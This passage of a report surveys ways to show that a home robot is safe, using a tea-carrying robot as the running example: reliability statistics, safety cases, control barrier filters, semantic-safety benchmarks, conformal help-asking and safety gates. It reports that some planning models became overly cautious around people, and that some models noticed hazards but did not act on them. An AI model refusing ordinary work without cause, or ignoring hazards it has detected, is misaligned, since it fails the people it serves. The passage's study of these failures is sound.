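Assume that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

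e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the maker can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. The table shows what claiming lower rates would require. The lowest is the rate Sifakis gives for safety-critical tasks.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running day and night | 1,000 robots working an hour a day |
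|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | about 340 years | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | about 34,000 years | 820 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the middle requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

A maker with 100,000 robots in homes, each working an hour a day, would collect 3 million hours in a month, but only after selling the robots whose safety it wanted to prove. The results would also apply only to the software version tested. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) conclude that frequent updates make the traditional practice of checking a machine once before sale unworkable. They suggest automated checks that continue while the robot is in use.

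Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made the statistical argument for systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

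They use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. A rate of one in a million hours is only moderate reliability on their scale. Their argument therefore does not rule out demonstrating that rate for a mass-produced home robot, though doing so before launch would be slow and expensive.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each software fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, if a computer can check each response in a fraction of a second. It would not work for a tea carrier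 in a real living room, because the dog's movements can't be sped up.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

Simulation can make testing with the dog faster. A thousand computers, each running a virtual living room at ten times normal speed, would get through 3 million hours in under two weeks. But the 3/n bound would then apply only to the virtual living room. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if a rare event never happens in a simulation, nobody can tell whether it is rare in reality or whether errors in the simulator keep it from occurring. If the programmers never gave the virtual dog the ability to jump, the robot could run for a billion simulated hours without anyone learning what happens when a dog jumps at the cup.

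Physical tests also simplify the world. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing person and a person lying down. Neither cylinder resembles a child who crouches, crawls and grabs. Children and some older people may also fail to recognise the danger from a robot or be unable to get out of its way.

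The load also matters. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A test with an empty cup would not have revealed the problem with the faster stop.

Engineers can estimate the risk from each known hazard and add up the results, but the total leaves out any hazard they missed, so calculation alone cannot fill these gaps.

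### Arguing that the maker did what it reasonably could

Because numerical claims are so hard to support, Harper and Caleb-Solly are investigating a different safety argument. The maker would argue that it has reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a principle in British health and safety law that, as Devitt and colleagues note, also applies in Australian workplaces. In the interpretation Harper and Caleb-Solly use, the maker has to show one of the following:

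- Doing more was not reasonably practicable.
- No better practicable means existed.
- The cause of the harm was outside the scope of its undertaking.

The benchmark is what a competent safety engineer would have done. The evidence has to be objective, so the maker cannot rely on the experience or good intentions of its staff. The argument fails if a competent engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard that the maker overlooked.

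This argument can lead to a different conclusion from a numerical target. A robot that scalds somebody less than once in a million hours might meet the target even though its maker left out a cheap lid that would have prevented half the scalds. Another maker might adopt every practicable measure and still have a robot too dangerous to sell. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge the second problem and say that legislators have to set the limit of acceptable risk.

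To support the argument, the maker needs evidence that it searched exhaustively for hazards and safety measures, analysed the robot's whole scope of operation, and compared the costs and benefits of each measure. This is feasible in a factory, where a fence limits what the robot can encounter, but a home has no such limit. The maker can hardly say that a visiting child is outside the scope of a home robot, and engineers could always keep looking for hazards. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that in an unbounded environment it may be impossible to show that a cause of harm was out of scope or that further searching was impracticable.

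They believe ESHA can help because it would let a maker show that it had considered every category of thing in the home, even if not every instance. How far that helps depends on the accident. If a child climbs onto the tea carrier and falls, the maker could not plausibly call this unforeseeable, because the care-home list from 2012 already includes children playing with a robot. The looped lamp cord is less obvious, but Tsai and colleagues have now described it, so a competent engineer might be expected to know about it. Each published hazard or accident adds to what counts as foreseeable, so a maker's argument can become outdated even if the robot stays the same.

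Dogramadzi and colleagues think designers can credibly claim to have taken all reasonable steps if the robot is simple, has few tasks and works in predictable places. With more tasks and places, finding every non-mission interaction by hand becomes too expensive, and the claim is no longer credible. A general home robot is well past that point. They conclude that a dependable robot of this kind would have to recognise new features of its surroundings while running and develop safety functions for them. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2011), in *Online hazard analysis for autonomous robots*, had already judged the manufacturing industry's methods unsuitable for robots in unstructured environments. However, a robot that develops its own safety functions would change after testing, so its maker would have to justify the process by which it changes.

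### Scenario coverage and safety cases

A maker that cannot test every situation a robot may face can still measure how many its tests have included. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed this measure, called situation coverage, in 2015. Harper and Caleb-Solly have combined it with ESHA for a driverless vehicle, using ESHA's survey to choose the test scenarios and situation coverage to decide when there are enough.

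For the tea carrier, testers might list four positions for the child, three states of the dog, two of the rug, two kinds of light and two levels of tea in the cup. These combine into 96 situations. If the tests include 72 of them, coverage is 75%. Adding 15 more features with two states each would produce more than 3 million situations, so testers have to choose which features to include.

Test coverage depends on which situations the testers list. If nobody lists a child sitting on the robot, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including that situation. Covering a situation is also weak evidence that the robot handles it reliably. Even after 30 successful runs past the same sleeping dog, a failure rate of nearly 10% is still consistent with the results.

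UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, written mainly with road vehicles in mind. It is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main claim for the tea carrier might be that it will not scald anyone in the homes it is intended for. To support this, the maker could offer coverage figures for encounters with children, tests of whether the lid stays on when the cup falls, and an ESHA worksheet as evidence that it had looked for hazards.

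A safety case can use scenario coverage as one kind of evidence. Coverage is easier to check than the safety case itself, since anyone can verify whether the tests included 72 of the 96 situations. But a reviewer of the safety case can also challenge the choice of those 96, for example by asking why none of them includes a visiting toddler. The quality of the case then depends on the reviewer, who may accept a well-written argument based on weak evidence.

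Tsai and colleagues suggest that a claim about a home robot's safety should specify the outcome it protects, the supporting evidence and assumptions, who may change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover. By that standard, a maker that says its robot was "tested in 30 homes" would also have to say which harms the tests could detect and what it assumed about the people in those homes.

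### Recent analyses of home and care robots

Harper and Caleb-Solly warn that if a robot's training examples systematically leave something out, its behaviour is likely to have a similar omission. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic safety failures. For example, a model's training data may include thousands of successful deliveries but no case of a child pulling down a cup.

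*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes creating the missing examples from a hazard analysis. Engineers list everything worth protecting, identify how each could be harmed, and turn these possibilities into specific scenarios. They then simulate thousands of variations of each scenario, label them safe or unsafe, and use them to train the robot.

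Odinokov and Yavorskiy's worked example is a humanoid that puts cans on tables in a kindergarten. Since a child may bump into a table, the robot must place each can at least 10 centimetres from the edge. The simulated scenes vary the table, the can and the lighting, and the robot learns to detect the edge and override its task planner if a placement would break the rule. They describe this as an illustration and give no results from a trained robot. The rule would be inadequate for hot tea, because a toddler can easily reach a cup 11 centimetres from the edge. Simulating more scenes would not fix this, because the rule does not account for children reaching.

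Some newer methods use a language model for part of the hazard analysis. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a spoken or written command before the robot acts on it. The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person and a list of the robot's abilities. It checks for four types of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) from each of three sources (the task, the environment and the user), making 12 combinations. A consequential hazard is a danger left behind by an action that seems safe, such as putting a cup of hot tea on a low table.

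A method like this can take account of today's visitors, which a survey at the design stage cannot. But it depends on the description it receives, so if the description omits the dog, the model will probably not consider it. The model may also misjudge the information it does receive. Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on real injury reports. Each of the leading AI models tested violated at least 30% of the safety constraints when it had to consider the robot's physical limits, the physics and the images together, though newer models may do better.

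People can also search for hazards together with the robot. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) used lessons from such exercises to train a model that chooses a protective action, and tried it in household tasks with the humanoid robot Valkyrie. The robot took the action with the highest predicted benefit when it identified a hazard and otherwise carried on with the task, so a hazard it failed to notice would not have triggered any protection.

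Surveying a robot's surroundings cannot replace analysing its task. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied MammoBot, a two-armed robot meant to support patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. They combined adapted SHARD guide-words with a method that looks for unsafe commands even when every component works. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or people misunderstanding what the system was doing, rather than from broken parts.

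MammoBot works in a prepared room and needs a radiographer's approval to proceed, so these results may not apply to every home robot. But the tea carrier has at least one similar hazard. The robot could let go of the cup when it detects the older person's fingers, before the person has a firm grip. ESHA might not identify this hazard, because the handover is the main purpose of the trip.

Tsai and colleagues give the example closest to the tea trip. They imagine a household robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog, and ask whether it would still avoid spilling the drink on them after an unforeseen change.

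| Source of the change | Example | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A chair moves into the robot's path | The robot stops or goes around |
| The robot's state and history | A new task arrives while it is holding the drink | It puts the drink somewhere safe first |
| Command | Someone orders it to go dangerously fast | It limits its speed or refuses |
| Faulty or compromised component | The robot fails to detect a person | Something else blocks the unsafe movement |
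| Physical conditions | The floor is more slippery than expected | It compensates or stops |

They propose testing such changes in pairs of nearly identical runs. For the lamp, testers would change only the route of the cord and check whether the robot changes its behaviour. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has not recognised the hazard, even if the pitcher stays on the table. Paired tests can expose a problem without an accident, and they need far fewer runs than estimating a rare failure rate. The tests work only for differences the testers have thought of, and Tsai and colleagues accept that handling all five kinds of change would not guarantee safety in every home.

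A success rate leaves out injuries, so testers have to record more than whether the robot made its delivery. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording who or what a hazard could affect, what triggers it, which signals reveal it and how severe the harm could be. In the example of the child on the floor, testers would record the robot's speed and its distance from the child on every run, as well as whether the tea arrived.

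Those records would also show a failure that happens after the robot has detected the danger. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites research in which AI agents noticed hazards but did not plan safely around them over longer sequences of actions. A tea-carrying robot could correctly report a child ahead and still keep driving at the same speed.

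## Keeping a robot's behaviour within safe limits

A robot that reports a child ahead but keeps driving needs a safeguard between its decisions and its wheels. Some engineers want this safeguard to be a simple layer, separate from the learned model, that testers can verify on its own. Others argue that a simple layer covers only some of the dangers in a home, so the learned model must also account for safety when choosing actions.

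### A separate layer or a safer model

One reason to keep safety out of the model is that the model responds slowly. The streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's planning model for robots, accepts at most one camera image per second (Utomo, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2*). A child running at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres between images. When the model has to find a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). A short program that brakes when a laser scanner detects an obstacle can respond within a few hundredths of a second.

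A short program is easier to verify because an engineer can check every branch of it, which nobody can do for a model with billions of parameters. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap for robots run by general-purpose AI models, proposes a fast monitor outside the model. The monitor follows fixed rules and can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the model to finish reasoning.

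Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier model's ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The argument for building safety into the model as well is that a simple safety layer cannot measure some hazards. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional methods handle only hazards that engineers can define in advance as limits on the robot's state. For example, an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water.

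A simple layer also acts late. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision was wrong. On the tea trip, that decision might be setting off with a full, open cup while a child is running around. Once the child is half a metre away, the robot has no good option, because braking hard may spill the tea and braking gently may be too slow.

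*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how DeepMind combines high-level reasoning about hazards with lower-level physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance. The company compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has gaps but together they stop most accidents. This works only if the gaps are in different places. If the model and the collision avoidance use the same camera, a dirty lens weakens both.

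Few engineers would object to a simple safety layer for quantities that a sensor can measure directly, such as distance, speed, force and tilt. It is harder to decide how far a maker may rely on a learned model for dangers that no simple layer can measure.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

Most research deals with measurable dangers. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

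One approach is to keep the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time. The distance S it needs is roughly:

S = c(r + s) + vr + b + m

Here c is the speed at which a person approaches, r is the robot's reaction time, s is its stopping time, v is its speed, b is its braking distance and m is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a child runs towards a tea carrier that is moving at half a metre per second.

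| | Hard stop | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Distance the child covers at 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |
| Distance the robot covers | 0.18 m | 0.33 m |
| Margin | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Separation needed | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |

Braking gently enough to avoid spilling the tea doubles the distance the robot must keep from the child. Driving more slowly would hardly reduce that distance, because most of it allows for the child's movement. A lid on the cup would help more, since the robot could then brake hard.

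The other approach is to accept that contact may happen and make it harmless by limiting the robot's force and speed. The kinetic energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 40-kilogram robot has 5 joules at half a metre per second and 1.25 joules at half that speed. Padding and rounded edges spread the force over more skin.

The usual force limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, an essay on robot safety, notes that ISO moved most of this specification into its main industrial robot standard in 2025. The specification relies on measurements of pain in healthy adults, which don't cover a child sitting on the floor with their head about level with the robot's base. Force limits also don't prevent scalds from hot tea.

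### When stopping is not safe

If the robot exceeds one of these limits, the standard response is a protective stop. Machine builders distinguish three kinds. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, a category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes it but leaves the power on so that it holds its position.

Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs causes an accident, because the robot stays upright only while its leg motors keep making small corrections. Without them, it falls on whatever is beside it. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram humanoid drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than 90 times the energy of the wheeled robot above. This is one reason balancing robots need their own standard.

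Stopping a humanoid means having it stand still while its balance controller keeps running. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. But if the balance controller has a fault, the robot cannot safely stand still. It can at best fall less dangerously, for example by crouching first or falling away from the person. Sárosi's list of recent research trends includes control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls.

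Robots on wheels have similar problems when they are holding something.

| What the robot is doing | What a sudden stop can cause | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a full cup past the child | The tea spills, or stays within the child's reach | Brake gently, lift the cup and back away |
| Helping the older person out of a chair | The person is left half-standing | Keep supporting them and lower them back into the chair |
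| Closing its gripper on a finger | The finger stays trapped | Open the gripper |
| Pouring from a kettle | The water keeps flowing | Tilt the kettle back, then stop |

The safe state depends on the task, so a single stop button cannot trigger the right response unless the robot keeps track of what it is holding. A simple layer can do some of this tracking. For example, a wrist force sensor can detect a load without a learned model, although it can't distinguish a kettle from a vase.

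Cancelling a task raises the same issue. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* considers a user who changes their mind while the robot is grasping a cup. After sending a cancel command, the software has to confirm that the movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding state before it starts anything else. If the older person calls out "not now" while the robot is lifting the kettle, the robot should put the kettle down before it turns around.

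### How a safety filter works

A protective stop is abrupt. A safety filter can avoid many of these stops by acting earlier. It checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state.

The most common kind uses a control barrier function. Engineers choose a safety measure h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, so that h is zero or more whenever the state is safe. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

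dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The safety measure h can fall, but the limit on how fast it can fall tightens as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall any further.

Suppose the robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a child who is sitting still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. At a distance of 1.5 metres, h is 1.0 metre. With α at 1 per second, h may fall by at most 1.0 metre per second. Only the robot is moving, so it may approach the child at up to 1.0 metre per second.

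| Distance to the child | h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always approached the child as fast as the limit allowed would have h = e^(−t) after t seconds. It would be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres away after three, and would get closer to 0.5 metres without ever reaching it.

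If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition, so that it interferes with the task as little as possible. If the robot is commanded to drive straight at the child at 1.4 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 1.0. A command to drive at the same 1.4 metres per second, but at an angle of 60 degrees to the child, passes unchanged because the robot then approaches the child at only 0.7.

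The choice of α affects how hard the robot brakes, and so whether the tea spills. A robot using its full allowance brakes at α²h. In the example, this is initially 1 metre per second squared, which tilts the surface of the tea by about 6 degrees. If α were 2, the robot could approach at 2 metres per second from the same distance, but it would then have to brake four times as hard. The surface would tilt by about 22 degrees, and the tea would probably spill.

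If the child also moves towards the robot, h falls faster. If the child crawls at 0.6 metres per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the child runs at 2 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1 metre per second. If a wall is behind the robot, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. The engineers therefore have to show that a permitted command exists in every state the robot may enter, including in a corner.

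The filter also depends on the measurement of d. Suppose the camera misses the child, and the nearest thing it detects is the armchair, four metres away. The filter calculates h as 3.5 and allows any speed up to 3.5 metres per second. The robot keeps driving at half a metre per second and reaches the child, 1.5 metres away, after three seconds. Throughout those three seconds the calculated h stays well above zero, so anyone reading the log would conclude that the filter worked correctly.

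Engineers can allow for small errors by increasing the minimum distance, for example to 0.7 metres if the sensor may be wrong by 0.2. This does not help if the camera misses a child. A laser scanner or a bumper gives some protection because it responds to any solid object, whether or not the software recognises a child. The robot can also treat space it cannot see as occupied. If the corner of a sofa is one metre ahead, the robot would approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second, in case a child is behind the sofa.

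Even with a perfect distance sensor, a filter that kept every part of the robot half a metre from every person would prevent it from handing over the tea. The filter needs an exception for the older person, so someone or some other system has to identify that person. If a learned model does this and mistakes the child for the recipient, the filter will let the robot come within half a metre of the child, even though engineers have verified the filter itself.

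### Hazards that depend on what things are

*Semantic safety* deals with hazards that depend on what things are and how people use them. A robot's movements could be identical in a safe situation and a dangerous one. For example, half a metre from a toddler is a reasonable place to put a towel, but not a cup of hot tea. Similarly, a bottle of bleach is safe in a locked cupboard but dangerous beside a salad.

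Google DeepMind has developed ASIMOV, a series of tests for this ability. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the original version from images and hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also tested whether written rules, or "constitutions", improved the models' judgements. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the desired answers 87.6% of the time when it followed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 94.7% with the best of several constitutions.

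*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which is smaller but harder than its predecessor. An AI model wrote scenarios based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, and other models turned some of them into images and videos. Five people judged each written scenario and video, and the researchers removed cases on which the judges disagreed too much.

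In one written scenario, a three-year-old has one of their grandmother's pills in their mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether an action, such as immediately telling the grandmother, would make the injury less likely.

The table gives results for leading models in September 2025.

| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
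| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct, averaged over three top models |
| Injury | The same scenarios | Judge how an action affects the risk | 74% correct for top models |
| Video | 287 videos of 5 to 10 seconds | Find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body | Point to objects the robot may handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

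The models were better at describing a danger in words than at the things a robot has to do. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text. Smaller models, which can run on the robot without a network connection, generally did worse than larger ones. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 further images with rules, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models.

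Newer models do much better on DeepMind's safety tests. Utomo gives the following scores from a chart DeepMind published in July 2026.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

DeepMind released ER 1.6 only in April 2026, so changing the model could make a robot much safer, or less safe, within a few months. Even 93% is too low for a home if nothing else protects the child. If each pass within a metre of the child were like one item in the test, the robot would miss the child about once in 14 passes, or about once every three days at five passes a day.

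The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs other software. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to a vision-language-action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. For the tea carrier, a test might offer the planner a "carry cup" skill while a toddler stands in the doorway, and check whether the planner waits. Utomo notes that the scores for ASIMOV-Agentic are in a separate technical report, not in DeepMind's launch post.

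A high score would not show that a particular robot is safe in a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour and does not certify the whole system or settle what a robot may do at a given site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that existing safety tests do not measure timing from start to finish on real robots. A model could therefore pass even if its correct answer came too late to stop the tea from spilling.

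### Deciding when to ask for help

Asking a person can resolve some of this uncertainty, but a robot that asked about everything would be useless. A language model's wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones, so engineers need a way to use the model's confidence to decide when the robot should ask.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed a method called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a confidence threshold from past cases. For the tea carrier, it would work like this:

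1. The maker collects requests for which people have already identified the right action. Suppose there are 19.
2. For each request, the model lists possible actions and gives each one a probability. The error score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a confident correct answer has a score near 0.
3. The maker sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a target, such as 90%. It multiplies the target by one more than the number of requests (0.9 × 20 = 18) and takes the 18th score. Suppose this is 0.75.
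4. For a new request, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 25%.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the older person says "bring me my drink", and the model gives 55% to the tea, 35% to the water and 10% to the juice. The tea and the water both remain as options, so the robot asks which one. If the person says "bring me my tea" and the model gives the tea 92%, the robot brings it without asking.

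If new requests come from the same mix as the 19 old ones, the right action will be among the remaining actions at least 90% of the time, on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because poor calibration leads to a lower threshold and the robot asks more questions. A higher target also leads to more questions. At 95%, the maker would have to use the highest of the 19 scores, and a target of 99% would require at least 99 past requests.

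The guarantee depends on new requests resembling the old ones, so it may fail when a toddler visits a household of adults. It also counts all mistakes equally. The 10% of cases in which the right action is missing could be mix-ups between tea and water, or they could all be cases in which a hot drink should have stayed in the kitchen. A maker could calibrate separately for hot drinks, but would need enough past cases of each kind.

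In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac tried to reduce needless questions by giving the model a collection of past decisions, with explanations of why each was safe and matched the request. The model retrieves similar cases before it judges the options. Combined with conformal prediction, this method kept the statistical guarantee and led to fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo.

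Newer tests also cover uncertainty about what the robot sees and what the person wants. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists Ask-to-Act (2025), in which a robot must decide whether a vague request needs clarifying, and AbstainEQA (2026), which tests whether a model recognises that it has too little evidence to answer. The paper also cites PRISM, a test of unstated wishes, which found them to be "a significant bottleneck for all model families".

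A robot may also need help halfway through a task, so it must be able to recognise when the task is going badly. If it wrongly concludes that it is nearly finished, it is unlikely to ask for help. Hansen and Xu tested whether models could place each frame of a video in the correct fifth of a task. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, more often than the rival models they tested.

### Filters and monitors on learned models

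Recent experiments have added safeguards to learned models and measured the effect on task success. A filter might lower success, since it can only take options away from the model.

Adding a safety filter can raise a robot's task success. In *VLSA* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues put a control barrier filter called AEGIS between a vision-language-action model and a simulated arm, on tasks with obstacles. Obstacle avoidance improved by 59%, and task success rose by 17%. A collision often ruins the task, so preventing one can improve both results. Without obstacles, the filter would have had little to prevent and could only have hindered the task.

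*SafeVLA* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, built safety into the model itself by training it with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The model's total penalty for safety violations was about 84% lower than the best earlier method's, and its task success was nearly 4% higher. This supports the view that safety belongs in the model too. However, there was no separate layer to stop the remaining violations, and a trained preference is harder to verify than a speed limit.

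Spilling is difficult for an ordinary filter to prevent because it is hard to define with a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy had a filter learn the safety measure from camera images. The filter used a learned model of how scenes change to predict which actions would end in failure, and it kept a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. The same method could help a robot carry a cup of tea, but because the filter is itself learned, it can be wrong about scenes unlike its training data.

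LEASH makes a similar trade. Zhu and colleagues studied general-purpose AI models that control a robot arm step by step, and built a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones called RoboRisk. Most of the tasks test one of four abilities:

- Refusing a dangerous request, such as putting a phone in water
- Finding a safe way to do an ordinary job, such as moving a cup without passing it over a laptop
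- Reacting to a surprise, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell
- Remembering an earlier step, such as having heated the pan that somebody now wants in their hands

A run counted as harmful if it caused or could have caused harm, for example if the robot carried a knife over someone's hand. The six models' harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, which a distance filter would have allowed.

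Zhu and colleagues then added three checks, or gates, outside the planning model. One checks the request before planning starts, another checks each proposed action, and the last checks steps that the robot can't undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each gate uses a separate AI model that scores safety from the current camera images. If an action scores too low, the robot doesn't carry it out and the planner has to propose another.

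The gates reduced the harm rate for all six models and largely preserved their task success. Four of the models caused no harm on the physical robot. That is encouraging, but if each of the 13 physical tasks ran once, the true harm rate for those four models could still be about 20%.

The gates are separate from the planner, so a maker can keep them when it changes planning models, but that doesn't mean they have been verified. A gate that judges images is itself a learned model, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a language model acting as a safety judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe action sequences, either calling them safe or picking the wrong step. A family would still want a bumper switch and a speed limit that operate at a lower level than the gates.

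Gates also take time. In early tests, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task required ten or more checks, which would have added over three minutes to the tea trip. Zhu and colleagues switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice. Even so, a gate that checks an action before it starts cannot replace a filter that corrects the speed many times a second while the robot is moving.

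Too much caution can also stop a robot from working. On the physical robot, some of the planning models became overly cautious around people, though they had carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A home robot works around people nearly all the time, so its maker would have to test for this with real people in the room.

A runtime monitor checks for signs of failure and raises an alarm, but does not change any commands. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained one on the internal signals of vision-language-action models during successful and failed attempts. It predicts how likely the current attempt is to fail, including on tasks it was not trained on, and uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches failures earlier but also stops more attempts that would have succeeded.

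False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a good monitor. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tea trips would go wrong, and the monitor catches 18 of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 trips. That makes 49 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms are false. If each alarm calls the daughter, she may soon start to ignore them. The family can tolerate far more false alarms if each one only makes the robot slow down and hold the cup level for a few seconds.

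## What standards and law assume about autonomy

Before choosing an alarm threshold or a stopping distance, a maker has to know roughly what the robot will be doing and who will be nearby. Most product rules assume the maker knows this. Under these rules, the maker states the intended use, works out how people are likely to misuse the product, and reduces the risks of both before selling it. This works well for a kettle, because the maker can prepare for people boiling water in it and for people sometimes overfilling it or leaving it within a child's reach.

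The newest rules for robots rest on the same assumption. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers intended use and misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer".

### When the owner decides what the robot is for

A tea-carrying robot with a vision-language-action model accepts instructions in ordinary words, so the family largely decides its purpose after the sale. In one afternoon they might ask it to bring tea, hold a ladder and keep the child away from the stairs.

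The maker could state a narrow intended use, such as carrying lidded cups on level floors in a household of adults, which would make normal use manageable to assess. But a robot that can carry a lidded cup can also carry an open one, and the maker should expect someone to ask it to. Carrying an open cup is then foreseeable misuse, which the maker also has to assess. A broad intended use, such as "household tasks", would be more honest, but the maker would have to assess hazards that nobody can list in full.

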